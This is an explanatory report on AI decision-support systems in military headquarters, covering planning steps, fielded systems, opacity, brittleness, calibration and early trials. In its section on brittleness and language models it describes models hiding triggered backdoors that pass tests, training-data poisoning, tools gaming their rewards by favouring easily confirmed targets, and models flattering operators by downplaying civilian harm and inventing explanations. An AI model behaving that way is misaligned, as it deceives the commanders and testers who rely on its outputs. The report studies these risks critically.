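# AI decision support in military headquarters: opaque, unverifiable and brittle outputs, and the commander's responsibility

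## What AI decision-support systems do in a military headquarters

An AI decision-support system is software that uses machine learning to give a human decision-maker analyses, predictions or recommendations, without acting on them itself. Armies now supply these systems to the officers who plan operations, to summarise intelligence reports, draft plans and rank the options from which a commander chooses. A person reads the output and then decides, but this is a safeguard only if that person can tell good output from bad. Much of the debate is about whether officers can do so in the time they have, and who is responsible for the result if they can't.

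Decision-support software dates from the 1970s. According to *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026), the early systems relied on intricate decision trees, to which developers gradually added expert knowledge. Developers have since moved towards systems that learn patterns from large amounts of data.

### The commander, the staff and the running estimate

A commander holds authority over a unit and responsibility for what it does. In a brigade, a formation of a few thousand soldiers, the commander has a staff of officers who specialise in areas such as intelligence, operations, supply and engineering. Staff work consists of gathering and analysing information, planning and writing orders. According to an essay in War on the Rocks, a defence commentary outlet, staffs exist because no single person can absorb the changing intelligence, the condition of friendly units, the terrain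 and the supply limits while new decisions keep arriving. Each section of the staff therefore covers one part of the picture and passes its judgement up to the commander.

That judgement takes the form of a running estimate, which US Army doctrine defines as a "continuous assessment of the current situation". It contains facts, assumptions, the location and strength of friendly units, enemy activity, civilian considerations, and the section's conclusions and recommendations with the risk attached to each. In *Staff Processes in LSCO Pt. 2*, a paper from the US Army's lessons-learned centre on staff work in large-scale combat, Villanueva, Harrell and colleagues complain that commanders often leave meetings without the knowledge they need because staffs show them raw numbers. They illustrate the remedy with the sum 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. The commander needs the nine, but any staff officer must be able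 to produce the two, the four and the three on request so that someone else can verify the answer.

An AI tool can supply the nine quickly, but it is less certain that anyone in the headquarters can then produce the two, the four and the three.

### The seven steps of planning

The US Army plans using the military decision-making process, and other NATO armies work through similar stages. The Center for Army Lessons Learned's *Military Decisionmaking Process* (2015), a handbook for junior leaders, describes a method for understanding a mission, developing and comparing courses of action (candidate plans for achieving the mission), choosing one and writing the order. AI tools can now help with nearly every step.

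1. Receipt of mission. An order arrives from the higher headquarters. The staff collects maps, manuals and existing estimates, works out how much time it has, and sends subordinate units a warning order so that they can begin to prepare. A language model can digest the incoming order. One unit, whose account the Modern War Institute at West Point published, fed its division's order to an AI tool at this point and counted the step among the five planning functions where AI helped most.

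2. Mission analysis. The staff establishes what the order really requires: the stated and implied tasks, the resources, the constraints, and the facts and assumptions on which planning will rest. It also studies how enemy, terrain, weather and civilians will affect the operation. *Enhancing Mission Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment at the US Army's staff college in which two students with AI agents did this work alongside a conventional student staff of 14. An agent here is software that carries out a task of several stages for its user, such as drafting a running estimate.

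3. Course of action development. The staff devises the candidate plans. The US Army's research laboratory has built an experimental generator for this step, COA-GPT. Leaders can convey what they want by drawing on a shared map, and the software proposes plans. The Army Research Laboratory's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026) puts the aim as cutting planning from days or hours to seconds.

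4. Course of action analysis. Officers wargame each plan, playing it forward against the enemy's likely reactions to find where it breaks down. The staff college has tried language models here too, as *Accelerating Decision-Making* (2026) reports, and simulation software can do part of the same job.

5. Course of action comparison. The staff scores the plans against criteria that it chose during mission analysis, often in a table known as a decision matrix. Software can fill in the matrix and rank the results. The choice of criteria, and of how much each should count, remains a judgement whoever does the arithmetic.

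6. Course of action approval. The operations officer briefs the commander, who accepts a plan, changes it or asks for a new one. From the Green Notebook's *Field Grade Tales From a Former OC/T* (2018), by a former trainer of army units, has the staff crossing their fingers at this point that the commander will agree. AI can supply the ranking and the briefing slides, but the decision stays with the commander.

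7. Orders production. The operations officer writes the main order while the other sections draft annexes on their own subjects. Language models can produce much of this text. The same trainer warns that a vital task can get lost in an annex, and a drafting tool could lose one just as easily.

The steps depend on one another, and the 2015 handbook warns that early errors become more troublesome as planning goes on. A false assumption that a tool introduces in mission analysis will therefore shape the plans, the wargame and the ranking, and it may be well hidden by the time of approval. As a partial defence, the commander does a separate mission analysis while the staff does its own, and can judge the staff's work against it. A headquarters that uses AI to compress days into minutes would need to find time for the commander's analysis.

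Officers disagree about how far up the sequence AI belongs. In the Modern War Institute's account, AI should help only with the staff's supporting work, which includes comparing options, while the commander frames the problem, sets the overall approach and accepts risk. The War on the Rocks essay distinguishes between staff tasks that require little judgement, such as collecting data and assembling briefings, and those that require interpretation, such as synthesising intelligence and developing courses of action. The second view fits the newer tools better, because a tool that generates three plans also, in effect, determines which plans the commander never sees.

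### Four kinds of tool

Wood and colleagues argue against criticising or praising "AI" in general, because a fault in one type of system may not appear in another. Four types matter for headquarters work.

Image and signal classifiers label sensor data. For example, they may identify a shape in a drone photograph as a tank, or a radio emission as coming from an air-defence radar. The task is narrow, and an analyst can often look at the same photograph, but the classifier may still be unreliable. Wood and colleagues cite the facial-recognition firm Clearview AI, which has offered its services to Ukraine and whose overall reliability they call unclear.

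Data-fusion displays combine many sources into one picture, usually a map. Palantir, an American software company, sells one called MetaConstellation, which draws on satellites, radars, acoustic detectors, ship-tracking signals and social media posts. Users can set rules that trigger alerts and ask the system questions in ordinary language. A fused picture is both convenient and hard to check because the officer sees one symbol on the map where there may have been six reports, two of them out of date.

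An optimiser searches for the plan that best meets a stated goal within stated limits, such as the fastest route for 200 vehicles with a given amount of fuel. A simulator runs a plan under a set of rules to predict its outcome. Either can be conventional software with no machine learning, or can include learned components. The output depends heavily on the goal, limits and rules that people enter. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, distinguishes predictions based on physical laws from those that involve human behaviour, for which accurate models and directly observed data are lacking. A simulator may therefore give a reliable estimate of how long a column takes to cross a bridge, while its prediction of whether the defenders will flee is close to guesswork.

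Large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, generate text in response to text. They have spread quickly across staff work because they can summarise, draft, answer questions and propose plans. CSET warns that they can present false information confidently and fabricate justifications for it.

Fielded products combine these types. A classifier may produce labels, a fusion system may assemble them into a map, and a language model may then describe the map in a paragraph. A mistake in the labels can reach that paragraph without any visible sign.

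### Systems in use and on trial in 2026

The widest deployment is GenAI.mil, a portal that gives the workforce of the US Department of Defense (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) access to commercial language models. It opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the department added Grok and ChatGPT Mil, a version of OpenAI's product, on 31 August 2026. The department intends the portal for more than three million service members, civilian employees and contractors. The Army and the other services had adopted it as their preferred enterprise system by April 2026, according to DefenseScoop (2026). Anthropic's Claude is missing because of a contract dispute. Anthropic wanted to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and use with lethal autonomous weapons, while the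 department demanded access for any lawful purpose.

*ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* (Lopez) quotes Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth telling the workforce that AI "should be in your battle rhythm every single day". The approved uses are more modest. The department describes ChatGPT Mil as a tool for document-heavy unclassified work in planning, policy, logistics and administration, and an OpenAI official suggested using it to reconcile supply and maintenance updates or draft transport requirements. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Nextgov, 2026) reports that officials from both organisations said they did not want models on the portal used for combat. The portal is cleared only for information up to the sensitive but unclassified level, which would exclude most real battle plans. For classified networks, the department signed agreements in May 2026 with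 eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft. *Pentagon Signs Agreements With 8 Companies for Classified AI Deployment* (Edwards, 2026) lists support for decision-making among the purposes.

Agent Network is meant to support the commander's decision more directly. The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* announced it in June 2026 as a set of AI agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders "within seconds". The department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office leads the project with the US commands for the Pacific, Latin America and Europe. The project builds on Palantir's work for Maven Smart System, an existing programme used in targeting. MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management* reports that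 the agents are meant to recommend courses of action and will first be used for military decision-making and predictive targeting.

The department promises rigorous testing, and insists that Agent Network does not select or strike targets and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. In Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (2026), an intelligence security official outside the programme said of agents in general that tracking how every one performs is a major challenge, and expected that governing them all would be nearly impossible.

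These are mostly tools for large headquarters, and Agent Network serves joint commands far above a brigade. *Understanding LLM Limitations in Tactical Mission Planning* (2025) notes a persistent gap at lower tactical levels, where automated systems are harder to introduce at scale. COA-GPT is one attempt to help army planners directly, but it is still a research testbed. Soldiers tried it at Fort Irwin, California, in July 2026 during the Army's largest experimental exercise. Officers in allied armies are following the work. In *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Military Decision Making Process* (2025), a study of COA-GPT, the Italian Army major Gallitelli sees great gains in speed but warns against relying on quantitative measures when war is so uncertain.

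### Opacity, brittleness and two sorts of checking

A system is opaque when a user or developer cannot see how it got from its inputs to its output. In the sum above, this would mean seeing the nine when nobody can tell which numbers were added. Opacity comes in degrees, and it can affect engineers as much as officers.

Brittleness is a sharp fall in performance when conditions differ from those in which the system was trained or tested. A classifier that recognises armoured vehicles well in summer fields may miss them under snow. The sharpness of the fall makes brittleness dangerous, because a gradual decline would give users some warning.

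People often use "verification" for two different activities. System verification means showing, before use, that a system meets its stated requirements. Output checking means establishing whether a particular output is correct or sound before relying on it. A system that has passed verification can still produce wrong outputs. For example, if the requirement is to identify nine bridges in ten, a tool can miss one in ten and still meet it. Staff have to check outputs under time pressure, and this takes up the time that the tool was meant to save.

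Assurance is justified confidence, backed by recorded evidence, that a system is fit for a stated use. It applies only to that use, so evidence that a language model drafts supply requests well gives no assurance about using it to choose where to attack.

### An example: two places to cross a river

Suppose a brigade must cross a river tonight and has enough bridging equipment for only one crossing. The river is narrower at the northern site, and a good road leads to the bank. It is wider at the southern site, but woods hide the approach. The newest satellite images are two days old, and it has rained since. A decision-support system recommends the northern site with 85% confidence. The commander has two hours to decide.

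Before agreeing, the commander would want to know several things.

- What is the 85% a probability of? It might be the chance that the crossing succeeds, the chance that north is better than south, or an internal score that corresponds to neither.
- Has the figure earned belief? That depends on calibration, the match between a system's stated confidence and how often it is right. If the tool is well calibrated, about 15 in every 100 recommendations made at this level will be wrong. If it isn't, the number could mean almost anything.
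- What counted as success? A tool told to minimise crossing time will favour the narrow river and the good road, whatever the woods might have been worth.
- Which information did the tool use, and how old was it? Bridging equipment is exactly the kind of scarce asset whose condition Villanueva and colleagues expect a staff section to track, and the tool may or may not have had the latest estimate.
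- How much of the recommendation rests on the river and how much on the enemy? Engineers can measure width and current. CSET treats the question of what the enemy will do as one whose uncertainty no system can eliminate.
- What would reverse the recommendation: half a metre more water, or one enemy battery in a different place?
- Has anyone tested the tool on rivers, weather and opponents like these?
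- What happens if it is wrong? With one set of bridging equipment, a failed crossing in the north may leave no second attempt in the south, and the 85% says nothing about that cost.
- Which officer on the staff can explain the choice without reading the tool's own explanation aloud?

Two hours would be enough to settle some of these. A patrol can look at the northern bank, and the engineers can report on the bridge. But a headquarters that didn't have the tool's test history and its record at 85% before the order arrived will not get them by nightfall.

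## Why the outputs are hard to understand, hard to check and prone to sudden failure

Even with a week to study the river crossing instead of two hours, the staff might not be able to find out why the tool prefers the northern site. They still couldn't try both crossings and compare the results, and any track record the tool had would come from other rivers and other enemies. Each of these problems has its own causes, some much easier to remove than others.

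### Secrecy, lack of expertise and scale

Much of the writing on opacity starts from a 2016 article by Jenna Burrell, who traced opacity to secrecy, technical illiteracy, and the scale at which machine-learning algorithms work.

Secrecy means that a company or a state conceals how a system works. A supplier may treat its model and training data as trade secrets, and an army may then classify what it learns in its own tests. In their survey of military systems, Wood and colleagues had to extrapolate from public information when covering the more secret ones. Someone holds the missing facts, so a contract or a security clearance could release them. But *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) points out that people may not always want this, because anyone who understood in detail how a missile-launcher detector worked would also have a good idea of how to fool it.

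Lack of expertise is a more ordinary problem. Reading code and interpreting the statistics of a trained model are specialist skills, so an infantry officer on a brigade staff may have a system's full documentation and learn nothing from it. Training helps, as does having an engineer in the headquarters.

Scale is harder to deal with, as a small example shows. Suppose a simple planning aid scores the two crossing sites from 0 to 1 on width (50% of the total), road access (30%) and concealment (20%). North scores 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2, and south scores 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9. North totals 0.73 and south 0.55, so the aid ranks north first. An officer can work through this on paper, and can also work out what would reverse the ranking. If the weights for width and road access stayed in the same proportion to each other, concealment would have to count for more than 36% of the total before south scored higher.

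A neural network also multiplies its inputs by weights and adds up the results, but through many layers and with millions or billions of weights. A training process, rather than a person, set those weights by adjusting them in small steps until the network's outputs matched its examples. An engineer with full access can print every weight, but none of them will stand for a concept such as "concealment". *Data over dialogue* (2025) quotes Burrell's description of this as a mismatch between mathematical optimisation in many dimensions and "the demands of human-scale reasoning".

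*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) draws on Burrell to argue that different forms of opacity need different remedies. An army can't make a billion weights readable by negotiating a better contract, or gain access to a supplier's files by teaching its staff statistics. *Opacity as a Feature, Not a Flaw* (2025) distinguishes avoidable opacity, which comes from poor interfaces, thin documentation or secrecy, from opacity that is intrinsic to a complex model. If a supplier calls its product "a black box", the army should ask which kind of opacity the supplier means.

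### Opacity in practice and in principle

Some systems are opaque only in practice, meaning that a competent person could understand them, but not with the time and attention available. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) adds that frequent retraining makes this worse. If a full review takes three months and the developer retrains the model every month, each review will describe a version no longer in use.

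A system is opaque in principle when no human, including its developer, can understand it. Wood and Rebera suggest that this may happen because the underlying mathematics is not known, because people cannot say what a model's layers represent, or because a system rewrites its own program while running, so that nobody can later establish which code produced a given output. They conclude that virtually all machine-learning systems trained on large datasets are opaque both in practice and in principle. "In principle" may be too strong for some of these cases, since research could still reveal what a model's layers represent, though it could not recover code that a system overwrote without keeping a copy.

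The distinction matters a good deal to whoever buys the system, though little to the commander using it. Wood and Rebera exempt rule-based systems and certain small trained models, whose workings people can often read. An army that wants a tool to plan fuel deliveries can therefore choose a conventional optimiser and avoid most of the problem, but it has no such option for a tool that summarises 400 intelligence reports in ordinary language.

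*Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026), a philosophical study of machine learning in astronomy, describes a distinction between not knowing why a network gives a certain output for a certain input and not knowing why training left it with the weights it has. A commander needs to know why the system gave a particular output, while an engineer who must stop a fault from recurring needs to know why training produced those weights.

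*Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* describes a way to live with an opaque tool by judging it on its performance. If it gives the right outputs consistently enough, users can treat it as reliable under a specified range of conditions. Commanders already rely on officers who can't fully explain their own judgements, so the idea isn't new to them. But the approach only works if someone can tell right outputs from wrong ones and conditions stay within that range, and either requirement may fail in a headquarters at war.

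### When one model's output feeds another

Outputs become more opaque when one system feeds another. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) observes that the next authority in a chain typically receives only a final output, such as "high risk", without the data or model behind it or any indication of how prone to error it is. In a headquarters, a classifier might label a shape "possible launcher, 60%", which the fusion display then shows as a red symbol. A language model reading the display might then report that the enemy has long-range missiles in the southern woods. Each step makes the output easier to read but removes some of the information about its uncertainty.

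Errors also accumulate. If five successive stages are each right 95% of the time, their errors are independent and no stage corrects another, all five will be right only 77% of the time (0.95⁵). In practice, the errors are rarely independent, and a wrong location early on may cause a wrong route, fuel estimate and schedule that are all consistent with one another.

*Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) warns that each component in a chain can pass its own test while the chain produces compound failures that no single component detects. The paper adds that even a transparent, rule-based component will go wrong when its inputs are false. According to *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026), testing the whole chain shows testers the outcomes but not how they came about. To find and repair faults, an army would have to test both the components and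 the whole chain, and record what passed between the stages.

A chain also changes what the human decides. *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, a report that the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) commissioned from the researcher Arthur Holland Michel, considers tools that merge several analyses into one output, when a person was once involved in each step. The user may then have only one judgement to make, whether to rely on the system, and that judgement gets harder as the tool takes over more steps. In a conventional staff, the supply officer can object to the supply estimate before anyone builds a plan on it.

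### Why a plan has no answer key

When a classifier labels a shape as a tank, an analyst can check the label against the sensor data. Pfaff (2026), in *Fighting with Data*, a US Army War College monograph, contrasts this with a model-generated course of action, which nobody can know in advance will work. The plan is still hard to judge after the battle because, Pfaff writes, "a failed plan may still be the best one available", and a successful one may rest on a spurious correlation.

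The outcome of one battle is weak evidence of whether a tool's recommendation was right. If the northern crossing would succeed 60% of the time and the southern crossing 40% of the time, and failure would be equally damaging at either, then north is the right recommendation, yet it fails in four cases out of ten. A tool that wrongly recommended south would also appear right 40% of the time. The staff sees one result at one site, and would need many crossings in similar conditions to tell the good tool from the bad one.

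The record of outcomes also doesn't show what would have happened at the other site. If the brigade crosses successfully in the north, the southern crossing might have failed, or might have succeeded with half the losses. Medical researchers handle this problem by randomly choosing which patients receive a treatment, but no commander will choose crossing sites at random to build a dataset. The record is also biased because it covers only the recommendations that commanders followed. If they reject the ones that look foolish, the record will make the tool look more reliable than it is.

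Pfaff (2026), in *From Reliability to Fit*, borrows a distinction from the economists John Kay and Mervyn King between puzzles, which have a right answer that more data can help find, and mysteries, which have no objectively correct solution. Identifying a vehicle is a puzzle, while predicting what its commander intends is closer to a mystery. More information does not always help with mysteries. *Fighting with Data* points out that new evidence, even when relevant, can widen the range of probabilities that a careful person should consider.

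He proposes that staffs ask whether the whole arrangement of people, tools and data fits its environment, rather than whether the model is reliable. In every decision cycle, they would judge how well the system represents the situation, whether it generates plausible explanations and whether it adapts to feedback. He compares this to predators, which survive without catching all the prey they chase. The proposal is persuasive for decisions that a headquarters repeats, such as where to send drones each morning. It is less useful to a brigade with only one set of bridging equipment, because the brigade may have no later cycle in which to adapt.

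### Which claims are cheap to check

Many claims in a plan can be checked against a correct answer, even when the plan as a whole cannot. For example, a recommendation to cross in the north tonight combines claims that take very different amounts of work to check.

| Claim inside the recommendation | How the staff can check it | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| The bridge will carry the heaviest vehicle | Compare the vehicle's weight with the bridge's rated load | Damage to the bridge, softness of the banks |
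| The column has enough fuel | Multiply vehicles, distance and consumption | Detours, idling, an out-of-date fuel report |
| Known enemy guns can't reach the site | Measure the distance and compare it with the guns' range | Guns that nobody has found |
| The enemy expects a crossing in the south | Look for indirect signs, such as where reserves are moving | Almost everything, including whether the signs are a deception |
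| North is the better choice | Argue about it, or play both plans through | The result at the site not chosen |

The fuel check takes a minute. If 40 vehicles each burn 3 litres a kilometre over 90 kilometres, the column needs 10,800 litres, and either it has them or it doesn't. A course of action is viable if a force could carry it out within its limits of time, fuel, forces and terrain. One broken limit is enough to show that a plan is not viable, so a staff can reject a bad plan far more cheaply than it can confirm a good one. (How often AI planning tools fail on viability is something that tests can measure.)

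*Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) compares predictions about people with weather forecasts. Forecasters have enormous quantities of data but can predict the weather reliably only a week or so ahead, and an analyst who wants to predict uprisings has a few hundred past cases at most. The paper also cites a 2022 literature review which found that few tactical or operational models outside physics had ever been adequately validated, so inadequate validation is a problem older than machine learning.

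Some uncertainty will remain no matter how good the data is. Probasco and colleagues give the example of a fair coin. After enough tosses, an observer can be almost certain that the chance of heads is 50%, but still can't predict the next toss. An enemy commander is harder to predict than a coin in one respect, because he may change his plan based on what he thinks his opponent expects.

The way a tool words a claim can change which row of the table the claim belongs in. Probasco and colleagues contrast "there is a 90% chance of an uprising" with a statement that unrest followed within a given number of weeks in 90% of the cases where analysts had seen the same indicators. Staff can check the second version against the files. It also makes clear that someone must still judge whether today's case resembles the cases in the files.

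Staff can be tempted to check what is easy to check and treat the rest as checked. Gallitelli recalls the American use of enemy body counts to measure progress in Vietnam. Units reported the counts because they could, and often inflated them, but the counts were a poor measure of the enemy's determination to go on fighting. In a later survey, only 2% of American commanders thought they were an effective measure of progress. Software can have the same fault. *AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, describes how a tool might learn to put easily confirmed, low-value targets ahead of high-value ones because its training rewarded confirmation. Such a tool would do well in every check the staff had time to make, so they could miss the fault.

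### Changed terrain, season and behaviour

Developers measure a model's accuracy on examples that resemble the ones it learned from, so the figure depends on those examples as well as on the model. Distribution shift is a change, between training and use, in how often each combination of input (*x*, such as an image) and correct answer (*y*, such as "launcher") occurs. It can happen in several ways.

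- The inputs change. Snow, mud, a new camera or a different style of building alters *x*, although a launcher is still a launcher.
- The mixture changes. Launchers may be one vehicle in 50 in one sector and one in 1,000 in the next, which alters how often each *y* occurs.
- The meaning changes. Fuel trucks near the front used to precede an attack, and now the enemy sends them forward as a feint. The same *x* goes with a different *y*.

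Better cameras may help with the first of these changes, but no image, however sharp, will reveal the third.

Probasco and colleagues describe how civilian models that had successfully predicted shopping, traffic and supply chains began to fail in 2020, when the pandemic changed people's habits. They also argue that a model trained to find flooded buildings in overhead images of Houston would not necessarily work on images from Russia or Germany. They illustrate this with images from all three places but do not measure how much accuracy would be lost. An army has to test a headquarters tool in the place where it will be used to find out how much its performance degrades there.

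Accuracy can fall this sharply because training can teach a model to rely on the background instead of the object. *Fighting with Data* retells a well-known story about a classifier that appeared to distinguish huskies from wolves very well. Researchers then found that it was responding to snow, which was in the background for one animal and not for the other. Pfaff comments that the algorithm was good at classifying climate. Such a tool can score very well as long as the background and the animal go together, but its accuracy drops suddenly once they don't, because it never learned to tell the animals apart. A launcher detector trained only on pictures of roadside positions may have the same defect, and nobody will notice while the enemy stays near the roads.

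In war, unlike in many civilian uses, an enemy is trying to cause such a change. The ICRC warns that adversaries will behave in deliberately unpredictable and deceptive ways that quickly make training data obsolete. Pfaff illustrates inductive reasoning with the example of vehicles in a V formation, which have always preceded an attack. An enemy who suspects that his opponent relies on this pattern can send ten trucks forward in a V and attack somewhere else. Human analysts fall for such tricks too, but an enemy who discovers a flaw in a widely used model can exploit it against every headquarters that has the same version.

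Rosen and Anderson-Samways list more technical methods. An adversary might feed a system spoofed sensor data during operations, or corrupt its training data beforehand. Someone might also tamper with a model so that it behaves normally in tests but misbehaves when a particular trigger appears. They say that researchers have observed these failures in experiments with advanced models and that the failures could plausibly affect military systems, but they don't claim that this has happened in war. The hidden trigger is the most troubling for anyone who relies on testing, because the attacker has made sure the model will pass.

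Adversaries can make an AI system less reliable by hiding their equipment, even if they don't try to deceive the system. Probasco and colleagues note that adversaries take most care to hide their most valuable capabilities, which are often also their rarest. Developers will therefore tend to have the fewest examples of the equipment that a commander most needs to find.

Simpson, El Sawah and colleagues (2021) extend the argument to a whole theatre of war in *Agile, Antifragile, Artificial–Intelligence–Enabled Command and Control*. They warn of a "fragility trap", in which an army delegates more and more decisions to a system optimised for speed. Such a system might fail to recognise an unexpected event and keep issuing recommendations at the same pace. Their argument is theoretical and includes no measurements, but the warning about pace is still useful because a confused human staff usually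 slows down, and the delay alerts the commander.

### Language models and the wording of a question

The wording of a request can change a language model's answer even when nothing on the battlefield has changed. The model produces its answer piece by piece, and each piece depends on all the text before it, including the user's exact words. Two requests that mean the same to an officer are therefore different inputs to the model. "Compare the northern and southern sites" may get a balanced answer, while "Explain why the northern site is better" will probably get a case for the north. The order of the options or a stray detail from an earlier message can also change the answer. Many products choose each word partly at random, so even an identical request may get a different reply.

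Rosen and Anderson-Samways write that such systems also tend to give operators the answers that operators seem to want. For example, a system may play down the likely harm to civilians when an accurate figure would complicate the mission. Asking the model to explain its answer is a poor safeguard because it can make up the explanation. Probasco and colleagues add that these made-up explanations tend to match what the user expects.

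A staff can ask the same question in three ways, varying the order of the sites. If the recommendation changes, it gives the officers no reason to prefer either site. Getting the same recommendation each time shows that it is stable, but does little to show that it is right.

### Calibration, and confidence that stays high

A confidence figure should warn users when a tool is out of its depth. Whether it does so depends on the tool's calibration, which is perfect if, for every level of confidence *c*,

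P(output is correct | stated confidence = *c*) = *c*

Here P stands for probability, so outputs at 85% would be right 85% of the time. To measure how far a real system departs from this, testers sort its outputs into groups of similar confidence and compute the expected calibration error:

ECE = Σ (*n*ᵦ / *N*) × |accuracyᵦ − confidenceᵦ|

Here *n*ᵦ is the number of outputs in group *b* and *N* is the total. Each group contributes the gap between the accuracy and average confidence of its outputs, weighted by its share of the total.

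The following figures are invented, but they show what can happen when a unit moves.

| Outputs | Stated confidence | Right in familiar terrain | Right in new terrain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 85% | 84 | 55 |
| 100 | 60% | 62 | 50 |

In familiar terrain the error is 0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.02, or 1.5 percentage points, which is very good. In new terrain it is 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.10, or 20 points. Accuracy drops from 73% to about 53%, but the average confidence shown on the screen is 72.5% in both places.

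A classifier can report high confidence even when an object is unlike anything in its training data, because of how it computes the figure. The ICRC explains that such a system identifies a missile by how closely an object matches the objects labelled "missile" in its training data. A common method then turns the match scores into percentages that add up to 100 across the available labels. Suppose the only labels are "tank" and "truck", and an inflatable decoy scores 3 for tank and 1 for truck. The standard formula gives e³ / (e³ + e¹), or 88% for tank. This figure means that the object looks more like a tank than a truck, but it doesn't measure whether the object resembles anything in the training data. A percentage in a language model's prose may mean even less, because the model can write "85%" without calculating it.

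Checking calibration takes more cases than a headquarters is likely to have. If a tool has made 20 recommendations with 85% confidence and 17 turned out well, its record matches the stated confidence exactly, but is also compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 62% and 97%. With 170 successes out of 200, the range narrows to roughly 79% to 90%, but an army is unlikely to have 200 cases of an operation such as an opposed river crossing. The check also depends on somebody being able to judge whether each recommendation turned out well.

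A well-calibrated tool can still be useless. If 2% of the vehicles in an area are launchers, a program that assigns every vehicle a 2% chance of being a launcher is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't help anyone tell the launchers from the other vehicles.

### Twenty launchers among 1,000 vehicles

When targets are rare, most of a classifier's alerts can also be false, even if its error rates are low. For example, an area contains 1,000 vehicles, of which 20 are missile launchers. A classifier that detects 90% of launchers and raises a false alarm on 5% of other vehicles would flag 18 launchers and 49 other vehicles, so only about 27% of its alerts would be correct.

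It flags 18 of the 20 launchers. It also flags 5% of the other 980 vehicles, which is 49. The staff receives 67 flags, of which 18 are right, or 27%. In general, with a share *b* of launchers, a detection rate *d* and a false-alarm rate *f*,

share of flags that are right = *d* × *b* / (*d* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*))

The second term in the denominator dominates because nearly all the vehicles are harmless. Even a small error rate among the 980 harmless vehicles can produce more false alarms than there are correct detections among the other 20.

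The unit then moves to terrain where shadows and farm machinery confuse the classifier, and the false alarm rate rises to 20%. Even if detection stays at 90%, which is a generous assumption, the classifier now produces 196 false flags and still only 18 correct ones, so about 8% of its 214 flags are right.

| | Familiar terrain | New terrain |
|---|---|---|
| Launchers flagged | 18 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
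| False flags | 49 | 196 |
| All flags | 67 | 214 |
| Share of flags that are right | 27% | 8% |
| Vehicles classified correctly | 94.9% | 80.2% |
| Time to check every flag at 5 minutes each | 5 hours 35 minutes | 17 hours 50 minutes |

Overall accuracy, the figure a vendor would advertise, is the least informative row in the table, because a program that never flagged anything would classify 98% of these vehicles correctly.

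The staff in the field see only that flags have risen from 67 to 214 since yesterday. They don't have this table or know that the true number of launchers is 20, so they would naturally conclude that the enemy has brought up more. Looking closely at 20 randomly chosen flags would help, since about five should be real launchers if the tool is working as before and only one or two if it has degraded. But that takes more than an hour and a half, and somebody has to suspect the tool first. It also wouldn't find the two launchers that the classifier missed, because nobody is looking at the vehicles it didn't flag.

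### How the problems hide one another at the river

Suppose the tool at the river chains together a classifier, a fusion display, an optimiser and a language model. From the two-day-old images, the classifier has flagged 12 launchers in the southern woods, where the shadows are unlike anything in its training data. About three of the 12 would be real at the familiar rate of false alarms, and about one at the higher rate. In either case the map shows 12 symbols and the optimiser counts 12 launchers, so the southern site looks deadly and the tool gives the northern one its 85%.

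The 85% confidence figure doesn't account for how unfamiliar the woods are, so it hides the brittleness. The staff might still catch the error if it could see that the whole recommendation depends on those flags, but the chain is opaque, and the paragraph on the screen mostly describes the narrow river and the good road. Both are real advantages and easy to check, so the brigade sends its one available patrol to the northern bank. The patrol finds that the rain has softened the ground but left it passable, and the engineers confirm that the bridge will reach. Every check the staff had time for supports the recommendation, but none covered the southern woods.

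If the crossing fails, the officers will struggle to tell whether the cause was the wet bank, an enemy who had guessed the site, or bad luck, so they won't know which part of the chain to fix. If it succeeds, the headquarters will log another good recommendation at 85% and keep using the classifier, though nobody will have checked its label by going into the woods to count launchers.

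## Tests of AI planning tools on set military problems

A trial avoids some of the difficulty of judging a plan by its result, because the organisers know what the problem contains and can have experts assess every plan. The US Air Force ran three such trials in Las Vegas in 2025, under the name Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). They dealt with air operations, so they are only indirect evidence about armies, but software and serving personnel worked on similar problems and the trials produced figures for both.

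### The DASH trials of 2025

DASH-1, held in April, tested software for air battle managers, who direct aircraft during an operation. They had to work out which actions were possible, permissible and desirable when something appeared on their screens that might call for a strike, a rescue or a resupply. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) reports that US and Canadian crews first worked through a scenario with their usual tools, then a similar one with software that five teams of developers had written during the event. Average decision time fell to about a seventh, the software produced three times as many valid solutions, and its errors were "on par with human error". Because the crews used the software second, practice may account for some of the gain.

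The task in DASH-2, held in July, was to match aircraft and weapons to targets. Seven teams had two weeks to build their tools. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), Major General Robert Claude, a member of the team behind the trials, says the software generated ten courses of action in about eight seconds, while the staff took 16 minutes to generate three.

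Some of the software's plans would not have worked. General Claude's example, in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, was a plan that used an infrared-guided weapon in cloudy weather. Cloud can hide a target from an infrared sensor, so the weapon might not find it. Such a mistake is hard to spot because the aircraft, the weapon and the target can all look right until somebody compares the weapon with the forecast. General Claude blamed the two-week deadline, which left no time to build in all the checks.

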